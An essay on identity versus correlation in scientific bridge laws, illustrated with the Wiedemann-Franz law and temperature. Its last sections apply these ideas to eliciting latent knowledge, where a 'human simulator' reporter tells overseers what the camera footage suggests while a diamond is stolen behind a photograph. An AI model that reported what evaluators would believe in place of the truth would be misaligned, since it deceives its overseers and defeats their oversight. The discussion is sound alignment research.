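In McCauley's account, scientists often propose an identity early in their research, rather than waiting until a correlation has resisted explanation for years, and many go on assuming it until results clearly count against it. McCauley and Bechtel describe such identities as aids to discovery in both sciences involved, because they lead researchers to more detailed hypotheses about how the two levels connect.

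Leibniz's principle shows how evidence can favour an identity over a correlation. If light is an electromagnetic wave, then everything true of light must be true of electromagnetic waves of the same wavelength, so every known fact about one becomes a prediction about the other. In the late 1880s the physicist Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves with electrical equipment and found that they reflected, refracted and showed polarisation, as light does. Two separate waves that merely travelled together need not have shared all these features. Hertz's results were therefore more probable if light was an electromagnetic wave than if the two were only correlated, so by Bayes' theorem they favoured the identity.

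Someone who believes in two waves could still add afterwards that the second wave copies the first in these respects too. The amended theory would fit the data perfectly, but its supporters would have learned what to add from the people who assumed the identity, and they would have to amend it again after each new discovery.

The identity claims used in reductive explanations are narrower than Causey's theory suggests. McCauley points out that a reductive explanation seldom requires scientists to match every attribute of the two things. They match the causal properties that matter for the explanation, which each theory specifies independently, so causal theories help to justify an identity that has no causal explanation. McCauley agrees with Causey that successful explanations are the best evidence for identities, but he objects to treating this evidence as a check made after the reduction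 is complete, because researchers posit the identity to find out whether the explanation is plausible.

Philosophers have often given more weight to simplicity. According to *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, J. J. C. Smart, a founder of the mind-brain identity theory, held that metaphysical theories of the mind make no competing empirical predictions, so we should judge them by virtues such as simplicity. McCauley denies that simplicity guarantees the truth of a proposed identity, writing, "Suggestive source, perhaps, guarantor, hardly!" He cites Karl Popper's worry that materialists were giving up interesting problems by persuading themselves that the world would be simpler without those problems.

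Both points seem right, but they apply to different rival hypotheses. Simplicity is a good reason to reject a second light wave that copies the first in every respect, since rejecting it doesn't dismiss any open problem. It is a poor reason to treat two properties as identical when researchers have compared them in only a few respects, because they may differ in the others.

### Whether identities explain or only restate

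If successful explanations are the evidence for identities, it matters whether identities explain anything. Ned Block, in a passage Morris quotes, says the reason to accept identities is that they provide explanations that would otherwise be unavailable, without taking away other explanations or creating new puzzles. This is an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the facts better than its rivals.

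Philosophers have differed over which facts an identity explains. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin claim that an identity explains a correlation. On their view, pain occurs with the firing of certain nerve fibres because pain is the firing of those fibres. Block and Stalnaker's *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999) is sometimes grouped with their work, but the argument Morris attributes to Block and Stalnaker concerns causal facts. Their example is the fact that cooling water makes it freeze.

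1. Physics explains why lowering the mean kinetic energy of H₂O molecules causes them to form a lattice, a regular arrangement in space.
2. Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, water is H₂O, and freezing is the formation of the lattice.
3. Therefore lowering the temperature of water causes it to freeze.

The argument shows that cooling causes freezing if step 2 states identities, but with correlations it shows only that freezing regularly follows cooling. A fall in air pressure brings a storm and also makes a barometer's needle drop, but the needle doesn't cause the storm. If temperature merely accompanied molecular energy, a drop in temperature might likewise come before freezing without causing it.

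In 1966 Jaegwon Kim set out the reasoning that Hill and McLaughlin later defended, and added that the identities themselves need no explanation: "Water just is H₂O, and pain just is brain state B." But in *Explanatory Arguments for Type Physicalism and Why They Don’t Work*, a chapter of a 2005 book, he argued against supporting type physicalism, the view that kinds of mental state are kinds of physical state, by appeal to what identities explain. Morris reports his main complaint, which is that an identity only lets us redescribe a lower-level fact. If freezing is lattice formation, then explaining the lattice formation already explains the freezing, and there is no further fact for the identity to explain.

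Block answered that explanation depends on how the facts are described. A person can know that a pond froze without knowing that a lattice formed, and she can likewise explain the lattice without explaining the freezing. He granted that Kim is right if "explain" is used in a sense that ignores descriptions. As Morris observes, Block's answer shows only that identities can explain. To show that they give the best explanation, one would have to compare them with the alternatives.

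Kim's complaint is more damaging to Hill and McLaughlin than to Block and Stalnaker. An identity leaves no correlation to explain, as Causey saw, so it removes Hill and McLaughlin's question instead of answering it. The freezing argument needs only an independent reason to think that cooling causes freezing, not a correlation to explain, and everyday experience seems to supply that reason. An opponent could reply that nobody has ever lowered the temperature of water without also lowering the energy of its molecules, so experience can't show which of the two causes the freezing. This reply is consistent, but she must either give up the ordinary belief that cooling causes freezing or accept that freezing has two sufficient causes every time.

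Morris finds a tension in the identity theorists' claim that identities explain things but have no explanation themselves. If moving from one description of a fact to another is enough for explanation, then identities can explain other identities. For example, Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens because Mark Twain is Samuel Langhorne and Samuel Langhorne is Samuel Clemens. But if an identity expresses only the trivial fact that a thing is itself, it neither has an explanation nor explains anything. Morris concludes that identities do have explanations in the first sense, though not deep ones, and that the lack of one is no reason to doubt an identity. This suggests a more modest version of Causey's test, on which an unexplained correlation between distinct properties means the account of the world is incomplete, but an unexplained identity does not.

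Lewis uses definitions to get from evidence to identity, so his method doesn't depend on what identities explain. Applied to water, it defines the word by a role (the clear liquid in rivers, and so on), and chemists then find that H₂O fills that role. Block and Stalnaker deny that such definitions are available, and think one could consistently accept that H₂O fills the role and still deny that it is water. Schwarz disagrees, arguing that if a definition fits only one thing, the term refers to that thing, and a doubter could consistently suppose at most that something else will turn out to fit it as well. *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson 2001) defends the view that reductive explanation needs this kind of analysis. Where there is an agreed definition, evidence about what fills the role can settle an identity without appeal to simplicity. Temperature remains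 a difficult case, for the reason Feyerabend gave.

### Properties that could not come apart

Clarke (2019), in *The Correlation Argument for Reductionism*, tries to close the gap between the two readings with metaphysics, arguing that if two properties necessarily go together, they are one property. By "necessarily" he means that nothing could have one without the other, whatever the laws of nature might have been. For illustration, he supposes that a liquid is alkaline exactly when it contains hydroxide or ammonium ions. Let p be the event that the liquid is alkaline tomorrow, and q the event that it contains one of these ions tomorrow.

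1. One event causes another if it comes earlier and makes the other more probable. For a cause C and an effect E, the requirement on probability is equivalent to P(E and C) > P(E) × P(C).
2. Since p can't occur without q, or q without p, the probability of one without the other is zero. So P(p) = P(q), and P(E and p) = P(E and q) for any event E.
3. p therefore makes E more probable exactly when q does. The two are also simultaneous, so they have the same effects. The same reasoning shows that they have the same causes.
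4. Properties whose events always share their causes and effects have the same causal powers.
5. Properties with the same causal powers are the same property.

Clarke calls the account of causation in step 1 very crude, since it goes wrong when two events have a common cause, but he thinks the argument also works with better accounts. He gives a parallel version in which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. He wants those who believe in distinct properties to say which premise they reject, though he doesn't claim to have refuted them. He warns that rejecting any premise has unwelcome consequences. For example, if causes need not make a difference to their effects, it becomes mysterious how scientists discover causes.

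The argument would prove too much if it required only that a law of nature link the properties. An exceptionless law would also make the probability of one without the other zero, if the probabilities assume the law. If a law of biology linked hearts to kidneys, the crude version would imply that kidneys cause the pumping of the blood, and that having a heart and having kidneys are the same property. Requiring the stronger kind of necessity avoids this result, because under other laws an animal could have a heart and no kidneys. Clarke accepts that someone might believe only in the lawful link. He asks anyone who does to say what makes a link lawful, and to show that their reasons for believing in it are not also reasons for believing in the stronger link.

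Horgan claims in *Supervenient Bridge Laws* that bridge laws hold in every possible world where the reducing theory is true. His claim doesn't cover worlds where that theory is false. Heat might have been a fluid, as many eighteenth-century chemists believed, and in such a world temperature would presumably not be correlated with molecular energy. Someone who follows Horgan can therefore accept everything Clarke assumes about causes and powers and still regard temperature and molecular energy as two properties, because the connection she believes in is stronger than an ordinary correlation but too weak for Clarke's argument.

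Someone who accepts the identity would describe the fluid world differently. Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, most identity theorists hold that a theoretical identity is necessary if it is true. They would say that the fluid world contains something that affects thermometers much as temperature does, but no temperature without molecular energy. No observation can decide between these descriptions, since nobody can visit the fluid world. Each side bases its description on its view of the identity. Clarke's argument has the same problem. Even if every step is valid, we need to know that no possible case separates A from B, and the most natural reason to believe this is that A and B are the same.

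### What still separates the readings

The two readings still differ in what their defenders must accept and explain. A defender of the correlational reading must accept an additional law and say whether A, B or both produce the effects that people attribute to them. A defender of the identity reading has to do neither, but takes a greater risk, since a single real difference between A and B would refute the identity. They must also explain away every apparent difference, such as the gap between the strict and the statistical second law.

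The two readings also lead to different research. Someone who thinks two properties are distinct will look for what connects them, while someone who thinks they are one will look for facts about the first that should also hold of the second. If physicists had thought thermal and electrical conductivity were the same property, they would have had no reason to look for the electrons that carry both heat and charge. If they had thought light only accompanied electromagnetic waves, they could have spent years looking for a mechanism that kept the two together. The measurements that suggested each link might not have revealed either mistake.

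## What each reading implies about unfamiliar cases

A physicist who thinks temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy and a second who thinks a strict law connects them will make the same prediction about an untested gas. A third thinks temperature and energy have gone together only because of a feature that all the gases tested so far share, so she can't be sure about the new gas until she knows whether it has that feature. The usual division between identity and correlation still groups her with the second physicist, because both think the properties are distinct.

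To make predictions, we need to divide bridge principles more finely, into three grades. The strongest is an identity. The next is a strict lawful coextension, in which two distinct properties occur together wherever the laws of nature hold. The weakest is a conditional regularity, in which two distinct properties occur together only while some background fact, called a sustaining condition, holds. For example, two lamps wired to one switch light up together until somebody rewires one of them.

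### Why a true identity has no exceptions

Kripke (1971), in *Identity and Necessity*, set out an argument that, as he noted, philosophers had already stated many times:

1. If x is y, then whatever is true of x is true of y.
2. Everything is necessarily identical with itself, so x is necessarily identical with x.
3. If x is y, then by step 1 what is true of x in step 2 is also true of y, so y is necessarily identical with x.
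4. Therefore, if x is y, no possible case separates them.

"Necessarily" here covers only the situations in which the thing exists. Many philosophers still found the conclusion paradoxical, because some identity statements could plainly have been false. For example, the first Postmaster General of the United States was the inventor of bifocals, but Benjamin Franklin might have turned down the job. Kripke took his answer from Bertrand Russell. Franklin might not have done these things, but he could not have failed to be himself. The argument therefore establishes necessity only for identity statements whose terms pick out the same thing in every possible situation. Kripke called such terms rigid designators, and they include "Benjamin Franklin" but not "the inventor of bifocals."

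Kripke thought scientific terms such as "heat" and "water" were also rigid. The notes *kripke theoretical identities* quote his view that theoretical identities, such as "Heat is molecular motion", are generally "examples of the necessary a posteriori". A truth is a posteriori if we can know it only from experience. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), those who identified the mind with the brain had thought such identities were contingent as well as a posteriori, and Kripke argued that they were wrong about the contingency.

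Causey's phrase "contingent identity" needs the same correction, and "empirical identity" would have been a better name. He was right that the meanings of the words do not make such a statement true, but that does not mean the statement could have been false. If temperature is molecular energy, there is no possible case of one without the other, even though physicists needed experiments to discover that they are identical.

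### What can fail without breaking a law of nature

A case is physically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it, whether or not it has ever occurred.

| Grade of bridge | Where A and B go together | Can they come apart under the actual laws? | Can they come apart under other laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | In every possible case | No | No |
| Strict lawful coextension | Wherever the laws hold | No | Yes |
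| Conditional regularity | Where the sustaining condition holds | Yes | Yes |

An identity and a strict lawful coextension differ only where the laws of nature are different, and nobody will ever do an experiment there. Horgan's bridge laws, which hold wherever the reducing theory is true, are equally safe to extend to new cases as long as that theory is true of our world. In Newton's physics, for example, a body's resistance to acceleration and its response to gravity are two quantities, and they have stayed proportional in every material that physicists have tested. Whether a law joins two properties here or there is only one property, as many physicists have thought since Einstein, a newly made alloy should fall in a vacuum as fast as lead does.

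Only a conditional regularity can fail in a physically possible case. Adding the condition to the regularity would make it a strict law, but nobody could apply that law to a new case without knowing whether the condition holds there. Prediction therefore depends mainly on what keeps A and B together and whether it will still be present. The Wiedemann-Franz law is a good example to study because physicists know what keeps its two properties together and have looked hard for cases where the law fails.

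### Copper, and the condition behind the law

In the form κ = LσT, the law predicts the thermal conductivity that a metal owes to its electrons from its electrical conductivity and temperature. The theoretical value of L, the Lorenz number, is about 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ W·Ω/K². At 293 K, or 20 °C, copper has an electrical conductivity of about 5.96 × 10⁷ siemens per metre, so

κ ≈ (2.44 × 10⁻⁸) × (5.96 × 10⁷) × 293 ≈ 426 W/(m·K)

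The measured value is near 400, so we can predict copper's heat conductivity to within about 7 per cent from an electrical measurement and a thermometer reading.

Other metals fit less closely. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) gives Lorenz numbers at 273 K that range from 2.12 × 10⁻⁸ for sodium, 13 per cent below the theoretical value, to 2.90 × 10⁻⁸ for niobium, 19 per cent above it. *Wiedemann-Franz law and Fermi liquids* (Lavasani, Bulmash and Das Sarma, 2018) reports that ordinary metals agree with the law to within 5 per cent at room temperature, which looks too generous beside these figures. People who rely on the law tend to check it. The method in *A computationally efficient approach for predicting the transport properties of transition-metal alloys* (2026) assumes that the law holds only as long as the calculated L stays between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ over the working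 range of temperatures.

A simple electron theory shows what the law depends on. Let n be the number of electrons per unit volume, m and e the mass of an electron and the size of its charge, c the electrons' heat capacity per unit volume, and v the typical speed of those that carry the current. Collisions wear down any current, and τ is roughly the time they take to do it. Since they need not affect charge and heat equally, there are two such times:

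σ = ne²τ_σ/m  and  κ = cv²τ_κ/3

If we divide the second equation by the first and by T, we get

L = κ/(σT) = [cmv²/(3ne²T)] × [τ_κ/τ_σ]

In Arnold Sommerfeld's quantum theory of metals, the first bracket equals (π²/3)(k/e)², where k is Boltzmann's constant. Its value, 2.44 × 10⁻⁸, is the same for every metal. The second bracket equals 1 if collisions reduce the heat and electric currents at the same rate. The sustaining condition is therefore that the same electrons carry heat and charge, and that their collisions affect both alike.

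Lavasani and colleagues show that the two times are equal when the collisions are elastic, meaning that the electron changes direction but keeps its energy. Collisions with fixed impurities are elastic. Collisions with the vibrations of the crystal lattice can also change an electron's energy. After such a collision, an electron may keep moving in nearly the same direction, and so still carry its charge forward, but lose the extra energy that let it carry heat.

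In their calculations the law holds close to absolute zero, where impurities cause most of the collisions. Above that range it fails, because most collisions are then with lattice vibrations, which exchange energy with the electrons. In a very clean metal L can fall almost to zero there. At higher temperatures the law holds again, because each exchange is small compared with the electrons' thermal energy and the collisions are nearly elastic. Lavasani and colleagues put the characteristic temperature of the lattice at around 100 K for typical metals, so room temperature counts as high. An experimenter who worked only at room temperature could test many ordinary metals without discovering that the law holds only under certain conditions.

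Knowing the condition also helps us see where the law should still hold. Melting a metal destroys its crystal but leaves electrons to carry both heat and charge. In a 2024 paper, Milich, Schonfeld and colleagues measured the thermal conductivity of solid and molten tungsten and found that the Wiedemann-Franz law, applied to electrical measurements, described it well.

### Where heat and charge part company

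Vanadium dioxide is an insulator at room temperature and becomes a metal at about 340 K (67 °C). In 2017 Lee, Hippalgaonkar and colleagues, in *Anomalously low electronic thermal conductivity in metallic vanadium dioxide*, reported measurements on tiny single-crystal beams. Each beam hung between two pads, one of them heated, so that heat and charge flowed along the same path. As the material became metallic, its electrical conductivity rose from 4.6 × 10³ to 8.0 × 10⁵ siemens per metre. By the Wiedemann-Franz law, the electrons' contribution to thermal conductivity should have risen from almost nothing to 6.9 W/(m·K). (The rounded figures give about 6.6 at 340 K.) The total thermal conductivity rose by only about 0.2 W/(m·K).

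The law covers only the heat carried by electrons, but lattice vibrations carry heat too. Lee and colleagues estimated the lattice's share from calculations and X-ray data and subtracted it from the total. This left 0.72 W/(m·K) for the electrons, with an uncertainty of about 80 per cent. The resulting Lorenz number is 0.11 of the theoretical value, and they put its upper bound at less than 0.2. They attribute this to electrons interacting too strongly to behave as separate, long-lived carriers, so that charge and heat spread independently. If they are right, the sustaining condition is absent. Applying κ = LσT to vanadium dioxide with the theoretical Lorenz number gives a value that is far too high.

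The weak point is the subtraction of the lattice's share of the heat. Xia and Chan (2017), in *Renormalized Lattice Dynamics and Thermal Transport in VO2*, calculated that the lattice carries much less heat in the metallic phase than Lee and colleagues had estimated. The electrons would then carry more, and the departure from the law might not be large. *Kinetically Decoupled Electrical and Structural Phase Transitions in VO2* (2022) reports that a thin film had a thermal conductivity of about 4 W/(m·K) on both sides of the transition, and presents this as clear evidence that the electrons carry little heat. But a constant total also fits Xia and Chan's account if the lattice's share falls while the electrons' share rises.

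Lee and colleagues point out that the 6.9 W/(m·K) expected from the electrons alone is higher than the measured conductivity of the whole beam, a comparison that does not depend on the subtraction. Unless the measurements are wrong, the law therefore fails in these beams even if the lattice carries no heat, although it might fail by much less than a factor of nine.

The most direct evidence about the sustaining condition comes from an attempt to restore it. *Disorder recovers the Wiedemann-Franz law in the metallic phase of VO2* (2020) reports that bombarding vanadium dioxide with ions displaced atoms, which made elastic collisions more frequent. The law recovered gradually, and eventually in full. Lee and colleagues had already found that adding tungsten raised the Lorenz number, but they thought elastic collisions with the tungsten atoms might explain only part of the rise.

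A layered titanium carbide shows a similar discrepancy at room temperature. *Violation of the Wiedemann-Franz law and ultra-low thermal conductivity of Ti3C2Tx MXene* (2024) reports a thermal conductivity of 0.78 W/(m·K) and an electrical conductivity of at least 4.43 × 10⁵ siemens per metre. By the law, the electrons alone should contribute about 3.2 W/(m·K), roughly four times the reported thermal conductivity. The comparison is fair only if both figures are for the same direction through the material, which is why Lee and colleagues took such care over the direction of heat flow.

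Physicists may agree that the Wiedemann-Franz law has failed but disagree about why. In 2016, experimenters reported a failure in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, at temperatures of roughly 10 to 100 K. They explained it by a state in which electrons flow collectively, like a fluid. Tu and Das Sarma (2022), in *Wiedemann-Franz law in graphene*, argue that a gap in the electrons' allowed energies, perhaps caused by the material under the sheet, could have the same effect. *Universality in quantum critical flow of charge and heat in ultra-clean graphene* (2025) supports the fluid explanation with measurements on cleaner samples, though it mentions the rival model. The two explanations may predict failure in different samples, so what we should expect in an unfamiliar sample depends on which is right.

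Some apparent failures may come from the way the measurement is made. *Comment on Unusual violation of the Wiedemann-Franz law at ultralow temperatures* (2025) disputes a report that the law fails in three materials at less than one degree above absolute zero. At such temperatures, heat passes between the electrons and the lattice so slowly that the measured thermal conductivity drops, even if the electrons conduct heat as well as before. This method of measuring the electrons' conductivity depends on good thermal contact between the electrons and the lattice, a sustaining condition that holds unnoticed at ordinary temperatures.

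### A thermometer that boils away

Nagel gives a simpler example of an instrument outside its range. Imagine someone who learned the word "temperature" entirely from using a mercury thermometer, and who then hears of a substance that melts at 15,000 degrees. He may well call the statement meaningless, because the mercury in his thermometer would boil at a little over 350 °C.

Nagel thought elementary physics would resolve the puzzle. Scientists use "temperature" for a state of a body, and the expansion of mercury is only one of its effects. Changes in temperature also alter electrical resistance and can generate currents, as in a thermocouple. Laws connect the readings of instruments based on these effects, so scientists can use the word even where a mercury thermometer doesn't work.

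The link between the mercury's height and temperature is a conditional regularity, and its sustaining condition is that the mercury stays liquid. The physicist can measure temperatures above 350 °C because she has other instruments, which she can compare with the mercury where their ranges overlap. If she had identified temperature with the height of the mercury, she would have had to say that hotter bodies have no temperature.

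When a mercury thermometer fails, the failure is easy to see. A failure of κ = LσT is harder to notice, because the equation gives a value for vanadium dioxide just as it does for copper, and nothing about the value shows that it is wrong. The SmartVault's camera has the same drawback. Its footage matches the diamond's position as long as nobody interferes with the camera, but if someone puts a picture in front of the lens, the camera still produces footage that can look normal.

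### Whether believing in an identity makes extrapolation safer

If a true identity has no exceptions, someone who has established one may seem able to apply it anywhere. For example, if temperature is mean kinetic energy, a body at 15,000 degrees, where no mercury thermometer works, must have a corresponding mean kinetic energy. This would make the identity reading much more useful than the correlational one for unfamiliar cases.

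The difficulty lies in the word "established". Kripke's conclusion is that an identity is necessary if it is true, and the evidence that it is true comes from familiar cases. Let q be the probability that the sustaining condition, if there is one, holds in the new case. Then

P(bridge holds in the new case) = P(identity) + P(strict law) + q × P(conditional regularity)

Suppose a physicist gives these three possibilities 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the new case is strange enough that q is only 0.2. She should then be 92 per cent confident that the bridge principle will hold (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2). This sum already accounts for the necessity of identity by counting the first term in full, and that necessity gives her no reason to raise the 60 per cent. If she accepts the identity and ignores the alternatives, she will be certain that the principle will hold. More tests of the familiar kind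 wouldn't correct her, because a conditional regularity also passes them as long as its condition holds.

The claim that temperature is mean kinetic energy shows how such a mistake can happen. Physicists now define temperature more generally, by how fast a system's entropy S rises as it takes in energy E while its volume and composition stay fixed:

1/T = ∂S/∂E

Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements available to the system. For an ideal gas of N single atoms, this number is proportional to E^(3N/2), so S is (3/2)Nk ln E plus terms that do not depend on E. Then 1/T = (3/2)Nk/E, and the mean energy per atom is E/N = (3/2)kT. This bridge completed the derivation of the gas law, but here it is a result about systems whose number of arrangements grows with energy in this way.

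The electrons in a metal do not satisfy that condition. Quantum mechanics allows only one electron in each state, so most of them must occupy high-energy states, even at absolute zero. Lavasani and colleagues put the corresponding temperature scale, the Fermi temperature, at about 50,000 K for typical metals. The mean kinetic energy of an electron is then about (3/5)k × 50,000 K. Putting this into ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT gives a temperature of 20,000 K for the electrons in a metal bar at room temperature. Someone who believed the identity would have to expect these electrons to heat the atoms around them, but they do not. The light inside a furnace is a more extreme case because it has a temperature but no molecules.

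Paul Drude made this extrapolation in 1900. As Pizzochero explains, Drude's central idea was to extend the kinetic theory of gases to metals, treating their electrons as a classical gas. He therefore gave each electron a mean kinetic energy of (3/2)kT. Substituting c = (3/2)nk and mv² = 3kT into the formula for L gives L = (3/2)(k/e)², a little under half of Sommerfeld's value. For a metal at room temperature with a Fermi temperature of 50,000 K, Drude's heat capacity is about 50 times too large and his v² is over 100 times too small. These errors nearly cancel because L depends on the product of c and v².

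A mistaken extrapolation therefore seemed well supported. Pizzochero quotes the physicists Mott and Jones, who in 1936 called the explanation of the Wiedemann-Franz law the greatest success of Drude's theory, but he argues that the success was a coincidence. Lavasani and colleagues attribute it to Drude's correct assumption that the same carriers move both heat and charge and collide elastically. Both accounts can be correct. Drude was wrong about how electrons move, but he had assumed the sustaining condition of the law, which was enough to give a roughly correct ratio.

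A defender of the identity reading could restrict the claim, so that only the temperature of an ideal gas is mean kinetic energy. This is much safer, but before applying it to a new system one must check whether the system is enough like an ideal gas, as one would with a conditional regularity. Alternatively, the defender could follow Lewis and define "temperature" by a role, such as determining which way heat flows. The word then works like "Postmaster General", the title of an office that different people can hold. Mean kinetic energy may play the role in a gas and something else may play it in a metal, so this kind of identity statement can fail under the actual laws.

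It is probably best to identify temperature with the quantity given by the entropy definition, which covers the gas, the electrons and the light in the furnace. This identity deserves more trust on unfamiliar cases than "temperature is mean kinetic energy" because it has held in systems that differ much more from one another, not because it is an identity. The kinetic-energy claim could have kept passing tests on ordinary gases indefinitely. Someone who treated it as a regularity with an unknown condition would have had a reason to ask whether electrons met that condition, but someone who thought it stated what temperature is would not.

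## Two translations that agree on every training case

Temperature and kinetic energy both belong to the same gas, so we can ask whether they are one quantity. A reporter's bridge starts from a pattern of numbers in a computer, and that pattern is not a diamond. If the identity reading applies to reporters at all, the identity must hold between some other pair of things.

### From the numbers to the diamond

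Two links connect the pattern with the word "diamond". The pattern represents something, such as a stone on the pedestal, and that stone may be what the vault's owner calls "the diamond". Only the second link, between the stone and what the owner's word refers to, can be an identity. Similarly, a dot on a map of Austria represents a town without being one, and that town may be the one a traveller means by "Salzburg". If the mapmaker put the dot in the wrong place, the map is wrong about the town, but the traveller and the mapmaker still mean the same town.

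Christiano and colleagues describe these steps in a footnote. One correspondence links the predictor's network to reality, a second links reality to a human's picture of the world, and a good reporter combines the two. They admit that they can't say precisely what the combined translation should do, or even why we should expect one to exist.

The link from the pattern to the stone can fail in two ways. The predictor may be wrong about a particular case, for example if a thief uses a trick it cannot model and the pattern for "stone on the pedestal" stays active after the stone is gone. Or the pattern may only ever have represented a bright spot in the middle of the picture, which the stone usually causes.

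To decide which of these a pattern represents, we need some account of what it means for a model to know something. Christiano and colleagues have no definition, but they list three conditions that together would be strong evidence of knowledge. Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the thing in question, the model does better at its task because of that correlation, and the same feature explains its success in the case at hand. Meeting all three takes more than a correlation. In an example they use elsewhere, a thief puts up a fake screen that rips after he has left. To predict that the rip will reveal an empty pedestal, a model needs a variable that tracks the stone, because the bright spot stays in the picture until the screen rips. But they don't know how to test for these conditions in an arbitrary system.

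The link from the stone to the word can also fail if the word doesn't exactly fit anything. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that attributes flu to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fell ill after a party, the researchers would want the AI to agree that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern of illness that the overseers explain by miasma. If a poisoner had made the guests ill, they would want the AI to deny it, even though the overseers might blame miasma again. But a virus isn't bad air, so it is hard to call this an identity, and Feyerabend raised the same kind of difficulty about temperature. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and consider only questions, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", that already mean something to the human and would have a clear answer for anyone who understood what had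 happened.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Even if both links hold, a trained reporter may not use them. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that the same training could produce. The direct translator answers with what the world model represents as true. It converts the values the predictor has inferred into human terms, for example by checking which points in space contain the diamond, and reads the answer off the result. The human simulator answers with what a human evaluator would conclude from only the footage so far, the action sequence and the footage the predictor expects.

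Suppose a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and then steals the diamond. When asked whether the diamond is in the room, the direct translator answers no, because the world model represents the theft. The human simulator answers yes, because a person watching the footage would.

On cases simple enough for people to judge correctly, both reporters give the human answer, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Whether the diamond is in the room and whether a person would conclude that it is are different properties, but they have the same value on every training example. Labels that fail to distinguish two properties in this way are called aliased.

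When an evaluator makes a mistake, the human simulator fits the label better than the translator does. The simulator copies the mistake, and the training procedure marks the translator wrong. If no evaluator ever makes a mistake, the result depends on which rule the training procedure favours, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which that would be. They tried several ways of making the procedure favour the translator and found a counterexample to each.

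*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the distinction and proposes training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, so that users can later ask for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would reward. The proposal relies on experiments suggesting that models often have relevant knowledge before their outputs reliably express it. If so, the link from the pattern to the world often holds in language models, but this doesn't show that a particular reporter uses it.

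A commenter in the online discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* makes a more general argument. Two settings can share the same labelled easy cases but differ on the right answer to a new case. No rule for extrapolating from the labels can be right in both settings, so a rule that has to be safe must refuse to approve the new case. In the vault case, for example, one group of evaluators could call a diamond "safe" when it is in the room, and another could call it "safe" when it appears to be in the room. Their labels are identical on easy cases, so a reporter that learns from the labels alone cannot tell which group it is answering.

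### How a careful person gets it wrong

The human simulator does not have to imitate careless people. Christiano and colleagues assume that the evaluator reasons well, and we can write her reasoning as a formula. Let s be a history, a complete course of events as a human pictures it, and let P(s) be how probable she thinks it is before she sees anything. O(s) is what she would observe if s happened, and ω is what she actually observes, including the footage and the action sequence. She rules out every history that would have looked different, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and answers the question q from the result:

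HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Suppose she thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the diamond stays where it is, a 0.99 per cent chance that a thief takes it in view of the camera, and a 0.01 per cent chance that a thief takes it behind a photograph. The footage shows a quiet room. That rules out the visible theft, so the probability that the diamond is safe becomes 0.99/(0.99 + 0.0001), or about 99.99 per cent. If there is a photograph, she is wrong even though her reasoning is sound.

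The AI has its own histories s′, its own probabilities P′ and its own O′ for what each history would look like. Its histories might consist of arrangements of atoms, so the direct translator needs a map c that takes each of the AI's histories to a human one and carries its probability across:

TranslatorAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Both formulas use the same evidence, but their answers differ because the AI's model includes what the action sequence does, for example that one step swings a photograph in front of the lens. The evaluator sees the same sequence but can't tell what it does, so she can't use it to rule anything out. The human simulator doesn't use c, since it takes only ω from the AI and then applies the evaluator's formula.

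Christiano and colleagues work out a precise version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The AI represents every cell. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as the glider, a five-cell object that moves diagonally.

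To say whether there is a glider at a certain place and time, the translator looks up the arrangement of cells that makes a glider and adds up the probabilities of the AI's histories that contain it there. The simulator works out the counts that each history would produce and infers objects from those counts, as the humans would. Suppose the count in one block falls by five just as the count in the next block rises by five. The humans will probably infer that a glider has crossed the boundary. But if five unrelated cells died on one side while five others came to life on the other, the translator correctly answers that there is no glider.

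The Game of Life is the clearest example of an identity between what an AI represents and what a human term names, since a glider is just cells in a certain arrangement. The simulator works out from the cells what the humans can see and applies the word "glider" on that basis, without ever using the identity.

### Sklar and Causey applied to reporters

Christiano and colleagues don't frame the problem in Sklar's or Causey's terms, so the comparison is this reference's own. Philosophers have connected the two subjects before, though. Pärnpuu's 2016 University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, discusses how an AI's concepts relate to human ones under the headings of reduction, multiple realizability and incommensurability, the idea that two theories may lack a common measure.

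The human simulator depends on a correlation between the diamond being in the vault and a person concluding that it is. These are different states of affairs, and they go together only as long as the camera shows what is there. That is a sustaining condition, so the link is a conditional regularity, the weakest of the three grades. The direct translator uses the diamond's own position. "At a point between the vault's walls" and "inside the vault" describe the same state of affairs, the first in more detail.

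Causey's question about explanation gives the expected result here. It makes sense to ask why people conclude that the diamond is in the vault when it is. The explanation is that light travels from the stone to the lens, the camera records it, and someone looks at the screen. These steps are also where a thief could interfere. It makes no sense to ask what causes a diamond between the walls of the vault to be inside it.

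The comparison only goes so far, however. On Sklar's view, light and electromagnetic waves are the same thing. The direct translator still depends on a link between the pattern and the stone, which are never identical, so it will give a false answer whenever the predictor is wrong.

No experiment can separate the two readings of "temperature", since one is an identity and the other a strict law joining two properties. But the vault's owner can tell the two reporters apart by putting up a photograph, because the direct translator and the human simulator disagree about that case. The training data had no example of this kind with a correct label.

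### Choosing among a million plans

Even a rare disagreement between the two translations can do a lot of damage. Suppose the vault's AI can choose among a million plans, and 100 of them lose the diamond while making the cameras show it on its pedestal. The predictor is right about all million plans, so the direct translator always answers correctly. The human simulator is wrong only about those 100.

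The trainers draw 5,000 plans at random, and evaluators label them. Each lying plan has a 99.5 per cent chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

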